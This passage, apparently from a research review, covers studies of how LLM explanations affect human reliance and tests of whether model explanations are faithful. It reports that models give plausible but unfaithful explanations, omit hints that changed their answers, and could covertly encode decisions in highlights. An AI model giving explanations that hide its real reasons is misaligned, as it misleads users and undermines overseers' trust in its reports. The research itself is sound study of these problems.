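- Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. GPT-4o wrote explanations for both right and wrong answers, and each participant saw equal numbers of each.
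- Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. People judged whether answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and half of them were. There were 25 people in each condition.
- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) returned to LSAT questions, this time with explanations written by a language model. The model behind the recommendations was right 60% of the time.

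The table gives people's accuracy, including the fact-checking results from Si and colleagues. The exam figures are for explanations that argued only in favour of the answer.

| Task | Model right, no explanation | Model right, explanation | Model wrong, no explanation | Model wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, 2023 | 61% | 87% | 49% | 35% |
| Factual questions, 2025 | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
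| Exam problems, 2026 | 60.4% | 74.0% | 45.8% | 42.0% |
| LSAT questions, 2026 | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy on all four tasks when the model was right, and lowered it on three when the model was wrong. This drop was largest in the fact-checking study. The drop on the exam problems is based on only about 100 judgments in each condition and could easily be due to chance.

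How these effects balance depends on how often the model is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, where half the answers were wrong, average accuracy was 47.7% with explanations and 44.5% without. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 72% with explanations and 63% without, a larger gain. But someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. On these numbers, explanations mostly help by getting people to overrule a good model less often, which is of little use when the person is there to catch the model's mistakes.

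The 2026 LSAT study is the main exception. With the model's explanations, people were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its recommendation. They also beat the model's own 60%, so they can't just have been following it. Explanations by human experts helped much less (55.5%). Even with the model's explanations, people got fewer than half of the questions right when the recommendation was wrong.

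A larger experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), found that none of the explanations it tested significantly changed people's accuracy. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, or whether a person's income was above a threshold, from a short table of facts. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Much of the extra agreement seemed to be with wrong predictions, but this is less certain because the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and didn't raise agreement any further.

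GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are well behind the best models of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations from the same prompts and, after comparing the texts, didn't expect very different results. But nobody has shown this with participants, and a stronger model could change the outcome in either direction, because it would make fewer mistakes but might also write more convincing explanations for the ones it made.

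### Satisfied readers

Explanations improve people's opinion of an answer far more than they improve people's decisions. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings could not be used to tell which answers were right.

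Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask follow-up questions. Participants wanted to follow up on 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones when they saw no explanation, but about 28% of each when they saw one. Follow-up questions might have exposed some of the wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. DeepSeek R1 writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and participants found this trace helpful 56.5% of the time. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after R1 answered.

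*Critical or Compliant? (2025)* reports a similar problem with step-by-step reasoning that contained errors. People's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who reported more trust tended to notice fewer errors. Satisfaction isn't always misleading, though. In the 2026 LSAT study, people gave their highest ratings to the model-written explanations, which also helped them most.

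### Can readers check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They use this to account for why explanations so often fail to improve decisions.

Their main example is a program that reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than finding a route, so the person can accept the good answers and spend time only on the rest. If the line does cross a wall, there may still be another route, so the check can confirm the program's answer but not refute it.

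Many tasks that researchers study, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, don't allow such a check, because even true and relevant facts don't settle the answer.

Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. In 24 cases, they judged that the explanations didn't let readers verify the answer. Only three of these showed complementary performance, and those three also showed it without the explanations. In the other five, readers could verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance.

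The perfect match is a little suspicious, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. They also count as a success a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues had listed as a failure, on the grounds that the AI system alone outplayed top trivia players. Fok and Weld both co-wrote that earlier paper with Bansal.

Later experiments support the theory in part. Nobody can verify a stranger's income from a table of facts, and GPT-4o's explanations didn't help people predict it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. In the 2026 study, explanations of LSAT answers helped a great deal. The earlier LSAT result is harder to reconcile with the theory, since the questions were of the same kind. Perhaps an argument of one or two sentences leaves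 the reader too much to work out. In a sample of Bansal and colleagues' participants, only 2% of those in the LSAT task mentioned using the explanations to check the system's recommendation.

Readers also have to make the effort to check an explanation. GPT-4o's explanation for the wrong answer to the Brazil question gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of South America as about 430 million. Brazil's share is therefore roughly half, which contradicts the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves in this way. People noticed to some extent, but they still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

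Contradictions also mattered in the fact-checking study. When people correctly rejected GPT-3.5's answer, the most common reason they gave was that its explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then listed facts showing it was true. Readers will get this clue less often from models that contradict themselves less.

Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. For example, a correct route through a maze is correct regardless of how the program found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to learn over time what a model can and can't do.

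### What reduces overreliance?

One remedy is to show readers arguments for both sides. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain why each claim was true and why it was false. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right, because GPT-3.5 could also argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. GPT-3.5's argument against the claim correctly listed him as fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and some participants believed the second argument.

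Palod and colleagues also tried two-sided explanations, which give arguments for and against the answer. With these, people accepted more of the right answers than they did with no explanation, and fewer of the wrong ones (46.9%, compared with 54.2%). The paper concludes that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its figures don't support this.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
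|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People who read R1's full reasoning distinguished right from wrong answers just as well as those who read both arguments. The two-sided explanations mainly made people more cautious, which is useful when accepting a wrong answer is harmful. Each condition had 25 people, so most of these differences are uncertain.

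Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise in which the system also gave an argument for its second choice, but only when its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, probably because doubting a recommendation isn't enough to find the right answer.

Another remedy is to give people the evidence. In the fact-checking study, people who read only passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who read GPT-3.5's explanations. They did much better on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong (54% compared with 35%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. People who saw both the passages and the explanation were right on only 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and they took slightly longer than those who saw the passages alone.

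Kim and colleagues tested links to sources, which were real and mostly accurate. When the model's answer was wrong, readers were most accurate with links alone, at 31.8%, compared with 23.1% for links and an explanation together. When the answer was right, they were most accurate with both, at 79.9%, compared with 73.4% for links alone. Going by these figures, showing both is better overall if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Adding links to an explanation improved readers' accuracy whether the answer was right or wrong.

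Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Since participants chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were.

Other remedies try to slow readers down or make them doubt the answer. *PaperTrail (2026)* summarises earlier experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, made people rely less on wrong answers. These measures often took extra time and didn't reliably help people rely on the model only when it was right. Simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective. Questions that prompt users to reason about an answer look more promising. *Is That Clear? (2026)* cites evidence that they help people spot flawed claims, but also notes that people tend to give lower ratings to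 systems that make them deliberate, even when this reduces overreliance.

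## Are explanations learned from people accurate about the model?

A model trained to imitate human explanations is not trained to describe its own reasoning accurately, and better imitation would not fix this. Suppose one model compares the premise with the hypothesis, while another relies on single words such as "sleeping". If both imitate the same human explanations perfectly, they will write the same explanation whenever they choose the same label for the same pair, but that explanation can accurately describe the reasoning of at most one of them.

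A self-rationalizing model may still use the same information for its label and its explanation, even though nothing in its training requires this. Camburu warns that the biases that make a model's predictions suspect can also affect its explanations of them. One could compare these explanations with outside methods that estimate how much each part of the input influenced a prediction, but these methods can be unfaithful too.

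Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons, so researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Most of the tests below date from 2019 to 2023, and the models they use are tiny by 2026 standards.

### Do the label and the explanation depend on the same information?

Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for self-rationalizing T5 models trained on e-SNLI and CoS-E. One measures robustness equivalence, or whether noise affects the label and the explanation to a similar degree. They added random noise to the numbers that represent each input token. If the labels had become unreliable while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected inside the model.

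The model's answers and explanations deteriorated at similar noise levels. When asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" up to a noise variance of 15, with explanations such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the three-choice CoS-E questions, accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and the explanations were least useful at 20. Results were similar on the other datasets.

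This is weak evidence of a connection, because noise that stops a model from writing any valid answer would probably ruin whatever else it wrote, whether or not that was related to the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) also criticizes the test for having no strict threshold for how similar the two effects must be.

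The other test measures feature-importance agreement, or whether the same input tokens matter for both the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change in each token would affect each output. They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that mattered most for one output, retrained the model on the remaining text, and measured the effect on the other output. On all three datasets, hiding the tokens that mattered most for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than hiding random tokens did, and hiding those that mattered most for the label likewise made the explanations worse.

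A model can easily do worse than it does with random deletions, since many tokens are words like "the" that affect neither output. The violinist model, which chose its label from the word "sleeping" alone, would probably pass this test because its explanation, "Someone who is performing cannot be asleep", also depends on that word. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

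### Contradictory explanations

A model can also give itself away by contradicting itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the explain-then-predict model with attention from the original e-SNLI work. The search has four steps:

1. Train a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
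2. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a sentence pattern for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Have the second network produce a hypothesis that might lead the model to write one of these statements.
4. Give the model the original premise with the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation matches one of the statements word for word.

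In one example, the premise is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model chose entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it chose contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests that about 443 of the 540 are realistic, equal to 4.5% of the number of test examples. The true number could be higher because the search counted only exact matches. But the researchers found no contradictions when they searched by hand, so an ordinary user might rarely see one.

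Two explanations that contradict each other may both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about one photograph. Its explanation for one answer is that the image contains a dog, and its explanation for the other is that there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other, so that both explanations are faithful and the error is in its image recognition. The snowboarding model might likewise have used a false claim about snowboarding to choose its label, since its label predictor receives only the explanation.

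### Inserting a word that changes the label

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations leave out words that influenced the model's label. They inserted a word or short phrase into the input and, when the label changed, checked whether the new explanation mentioned the insertion.

In one example, the premise described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model chose neutral because "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it chose contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention the colour, even though adding the colour had changed the label.

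The insertions came from a T5 model trained to fill gaps with text that suits a given label, and from a simpler program that added random adjectives and adverbs. Each tried four positions and four candidates per position, so an example was tested with up to 32 insertions. An example counted as a failure if any insertion changed the predicted label without appearing in the explanation.

Atanasova and colleagues tested the four T5 designs that Hase and colleagues had compared for accuracy and simulatability. The table gives the percentage of test examples that failed. ComVE is the task of picking the less sensible of two sentences.

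| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, explanation written from the input alone | 34.63% | 51.06% | 48.20% |
| One model, explanation written for the predicted label | 31.05% | 48.62% | 42.90% |
| Two models, explanation written from the input alone | 35.63% | 59.04% | 48.70% |
| Two models, one explanation written for each possible label | 37.04% | 52.02% | 51.90% |

These figures do not mean that a third to a half of ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because more insertions would find more failures, and an explanation can leave out the inserted word but still give another genuine reason. Failures are still common among the examples whose label the researchers managed to change. On e-SNLI, 49% to 58% of these failed, depending on the design, and on the other two datasets 74% to 88% did.

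When the model's label changed, it clearly invented some explanations to fit the new one. For a premise about two women at a bar, the model first rejected the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar" and wrote "Two women are not three women." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "Three women are together at a bar", it chose entailment and wrote "Two women are three women."

The test can also miss unfaithful explanations, because it checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. If inserting "sleeping" makes a model choose "contradiction", the explanation "A performer is not sleeping" passes, even if the model never compared "sleeping" with the premise.

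### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

If an explanation gives the model's real reasons, those reasons alone should lead the model to the same label. Atanasova and colleagues tested this by turning explanations into new inputs.

On e-SNLI, the researchers used the standard sentence patterns. In one example, the original hypothesis was that some people were having a chat before going into the work building. The model chose neutral and wrote, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. The model chose entailment and explained that one sentence rephrases the other, which contradicts its first explanation.

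The ComVE test replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. One model was asked which sentence was less sensible, "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly picked the one about monkeys and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When it was then asked to choose between that explanation and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked its own explanation as less sensible.

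On ComVE, 22.7% to 40.3% of explanations failed, depending on the design. A model that guessed between the two sentences would fail half the time, so the worst result is close to chance. On e-SNLI, the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. About 17% to 24% of those failed, which is 7.7% to 9.7% of all test examples. The paper's text gives a maximum of 14%, which does not match its table.

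A model may also fail the test simply because the rebuilt inputs are shorter and odder than the ones it trained on. The test is hard to extend to new tasks. For example, the researchers found no rules for rebuilding CoS-E questions, whose explanations have no regular structure.

### Designs that are meant to be faithful by construction

Researchers can design a system so that the explanation has to influence the label, instead of testing explanations afterwards. The idea comes from work on highlights. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) used one model to extract snippets from a text and trained a separate classifier only on those snippets. The classifier is never given the rest of the text, so the snippets contain everything it used.

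This guarantee does not cover how the first model chose the snippets. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two ways the first model can make the decision itself without this being visible.

A model that selects highlights for a classifier can use them to encode the decision in a way that a reader would not notice. For example, it might highlight the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one, so that the classifier could ignore the words. To see whether such codes were possible, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions of three existing systems from the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles with four possible topics, they were right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carry some information about the decision, though this does not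 prove that the classifiers used it.

The first model can also highlight plausible evidence for a decision it made for other reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model trained to imitate human highlights might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and then highlight "disappointed". The classifier would then label the review negative too, and the reader would never learn about the bias. Imitating people makes this more likely, because people would not highlight "Iran".

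Free text gives the first model even more room to pass on a decision, since the wording of an e-SNLI explanation usually reveals its label. *NILE* describes a design meant to prevent this. Each of three GPT-2 models is trained on explanations for a different label and writes an explanation for every sentence pair. A classifier then scores each explanation together with the pair, and the system picks the label whose explanation scores highest. The GPT-2 models can't pass on a decision through the type of explanation they write, because the classifier always receives one of each type. Accuracy on SNLI was 90.7%, compared with 91.5% for a classifier given only the sentence pair.

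The classifier could still ignore an explanation's content. It could use the wording to work out which label it was scoring, then judge that label from the sentence pair. To discourage this, the researchers added training examples in which the classifier had to score the right explanation above explanations of the same type taken from other pairs. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with and without these examples.

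| What the classifier received | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair with its own explanations | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pair only | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Explanations only | 69.4% | 46.1% |
| Sentence pair with explanations from other pairs | 88.1% | 35.3% |

The second row follows from the design, because without explanations the classifier receives the same input for all three labels and can only guess. It therefore doesn't prove that either version relies on the explanations. The last row is more informative, because it shows that without the extra training, the classifier was almost as accurate with explanations of other sentence pairs as with the right ones, so it made little use of their content.

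With the extra training, accuracy fell almost to chance when the explanations did not belong to the pair. The classifier therefore needs explanations that fit the pair, but it may not follow their reasoning. Explanations from other pairs usually concern different people and events, so it may have learned only to check that the topics match. In normal use, all three explanations match the topic, and the classifier could still choose between them using the sentence pair. *NILE* acknowledges that the extra training leaves room for other shortcuts.

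Atanasova and colleagues' results do not favour separate models either. Their two-model designs failed the inserted-word test more often than the corresponding one-model designs in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 9 points. On the rebuilt inputs, the two-model designs did slightly worse on e-SNLI but clearly better on ComVE. They are not strict pipelines, because the label predictor also receives the original input.

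A different approach is to make the explanation depend more on the label. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) adds a training term that makes the explainer as uncertain as possible about its words when the label is hidden. This should prevent it from ignoring the prediction when it writes an explanation. But the term does not connect the explanation to how the model reached the label. The violinist explanation lacks that connection even though it already depends on the label.

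Sun instead starts from the model's behaviour and proposes two methods that use highlights extracted from a model to guide its free-text explanations. The faithfulness of these explanations then depends partly on how accurate the highlights are.

### Testing a guess about how the model decides

In *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, Braun and Kunz (2024) guessed how a model solves natural language inference, built a system that works that way, and compared it with the model. The model was GPT-3.5, which learned to explain from six human examples in its prompt rather than from fine-tuning.

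They guessed that GPT-3.5 compares phrases from the premise with phrases from the hypothesis and combines the results by fixed rules. If any two phrases contradict, the label is contradiction. If some phrase in the premise entails each phrase in the hypothesis, the label is entailment. Otherwise it is neutral. They implemented this as a Bayesian network, a statistical model with explicit dependencies between its variables. It compared subjects, verbs, objects, locations and clothing, and filled in templates to produce explanations such as "Grass is not the same as couch."

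Human raters found that 84.2% of GPT-3.5's explanations related phrases to each other in roughly this way. But the better of two networks matched GPT-3.5's labels only 55.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the gold labels.

GPT-3.5 may not follow the procedure its explanations describe, or the network may have carried out that procedure badly. Raters judged only 27.4% of the network's explanations factually correct, compared with 86.3% of GPT-3.5's. Braun and Kunz suspect that both the guess and the implementation were at fault. Even a close match would not have shown that GPT-3.5 follows the procedure, because different procedures can produce the same labels and similar sentences.

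### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of whether explanations are faithful do not measure faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, but the tests mostly change the input and compare the outputs, so they measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's answers and explanations fit together. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate processes and still be consistent. They compare such tests to a police interrogation, where a suspect who has not yet given inconsistent answers may still be lying, and the next question might expose the lie.

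They also found that the tests give conflicting results. They ran eight existing tests on 11 open models from 2023 or earlier, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. They prompted the models for explanations without fine-tuning them on human ones. On ComVE, Llama 2-7B-chat passed the inserted-word test 86% of the time and the rebuilt-input test 19% of the time, while Falcon-7B passed them 22% and 95% of the time. GPT-2 passed some tests on nearly every example and others on almost none, because its answers hardly changed when the input did.

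Some of these models could barely do the task, but the tests also gave conflicting results for the three that got more than 90% of the ComVE questions right. Two of them did better on the inserted-word test and the third did better on the rebuilt-input test, with gaps of 14 to 27 points.

Two sound tests can give different results because they measure different properties, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the tests are invalid. For example, an explanation can mention every influential word and still give an insufficient reason. Atanasova and colleagues saw a similar difference between their tests and took it as a reason to develop more. They also stated that a model with perfect results on both might still be unfaithful, so they largely agree with Parcalabescu and Frank about what a pass means.

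Failed tests are harder to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but a model can contradict itself while describing each decision accurately, as in the dog example. So a failed test is good evidence of a problem, but the problem may not be in the explanation. Failed tests can also help measure how often problems occur, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

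Behavioural tests are also practical for users because they require no knowledge of the network's internals. A user could expose the misleading explanation by trying the case of the violinist in bed.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no changes to the wording of the input. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer by hiding different combinations of tokens, and repeats this for every token of the explanation. After scaling, this gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and another for the explanation, C(E):

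CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between C(P) and C(E)

The score is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the violinist model's answer depends entirely on "sleeping", while its explanation depends equally on "performs" and "sleeping". The lists are then (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the score is about 0.71, so it would reflect some of the mismatch that feature-importance agreement would probably miss.

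On e-SNLI, the 11 models' average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the models used the input in nearly unrelated ways when answering and when explaining. This may be weak evidence about better models, because accuracy on these examples was between 21% and 54%, and guessing would give 33%. A faithful explanation could also score below 1, since writing a complete sentence may require input words that had no effect on the label.

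Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP closer to the model's inner workings than the other tests, but still a measure of self-consistency. They think a real test of faithfulness would have to examine the network itself. They admit that even then, it is unclear how much the process behind an answer could differ from the process behind its explanation before the explanation stopped being faithful.

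The table lists what a pass and a failure show for each test.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | The label and explanation break down at similar noise levels | The two are not closely connected in the model |
| Feature-importance agreement | Some of the same input words matter for both | The label and explanation depend on different words |
| Search for contradictions | This search found none | An explanation is unfaithful, or the model's reasoning is faulty |
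| Inserting a word | No tested insertion changed the label without appearing in the explanation | The explanation probably leaves out something that affected the label |
| Rebuilding the input | The stated reasons are enough to produce the same label | The reasons are not enough, or the unusual input misled the model |
| Swapping explanations in *NILE* | The classifier needs explanations that fit the input | The classifier largely ignores what the explanations say |
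| Comparison with a hypothesised procedure | The procedure could account for the model's outputs | The hypothesis is wrong, or its implementation is poor |
| CC-SHAP | The answer and explanation use the input in similar proportions | They use it differently, which may be partly due to the needs of writing a sentence |

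## Do current language models explain themselves more accurately?

Today's language models can explain their answers on request, so developers don't have to collect human explanations for each task and train a model on them. People still influence the explanations, because the models learned from human text and developers trained many of them further on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings favour plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

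Recent test results are mixed. Explanations from models released in 2025 helped observers predict how the same model would answer similar questions. But small models still rarely mentioned hints that had changed their answers, and even models trained to explain their unusual behaviour often got the cause wrong.

### Hints and changed questions in 2023

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints to questions to see whether models would mention them. According to *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, they found that a phrase such as "I think the answer is (A)" can change a model's answer, yet the model's written reasoning often doesn't mention the phrase. Fine-tuned explainers failed the inserted-word test in the same way.

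Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether people can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to other questions. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, for religious reasons. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead readers to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 said the opposite.

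For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using common sense to fill in missing facts. The researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of the questions to which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the questions

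An explanation is more general when it applies to a wider range of questions. A precise explanation can be false. For example, a model might explain that eagles can fly because all birds can, and then answer that penguins can fly.

On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model explained before or after it answered made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more precise.

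The 80% precision is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. An observer can also predict wrongly because they are missing a fact. In one example, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

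### A positive result in 2026

Mayne, Kang and colleagues added the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a car should hit in a moral dilemma.

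The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. An observer, itself a language model, received the model's answer to the first question and predicted the model's answer to the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The results are averages over five observers.

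The main score is the normalized simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7%. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations that the paper calls highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly when given the explanation.

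| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
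| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. The gain rose with every step in size in the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Very small models explained themselves badly, but above a modest size, larger models didn't reliably do better. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

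Most of the gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to how the original model decided, but its explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. Capable models probably judge such cases by similar criteria, so a good argument for an answer also helps predict what any of them will answer next.

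The paper emphasises the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which appeared in every model family, as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Some of this difference may come from the private reasoning that many of these models write before answering. The Gemma models do no such reasoning but still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

Explanations also reduced the observers' bias toward expecting a small change in the question to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest observers made this mistake least often and gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

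Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

The average normalized gain was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, explanations from the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models, including Gemma 3 4B, the best model overall, made predictions worse. In the income task, misleading explanations became more common when education or occupation was changed, but not when sex or race was. The models in that task seemed to have trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and showed little sign of hiding a social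 bias.

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. An observer that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8%, about twice the actual gain.

Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using both people and language models as observers. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

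### Why other studies are more negative

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, planted hints much as Turpin and colleagues had. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the correlation between whether a hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the hint. Before any special training, the correlation was 0.04 for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the explanations about which hints had mattered.

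*Investigating Training and Generalization* also reports low scores for untrained models, though these models were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025. Versions of Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2, named a word as the most important to their judgment of a tweet's sentiment, but hiding that word changed the judgment only 12% to 13% of the time. A high score is hard to get on this test, because even hiding the most influential word the researchers could find changed the judgment only 30% to 34% of the time.

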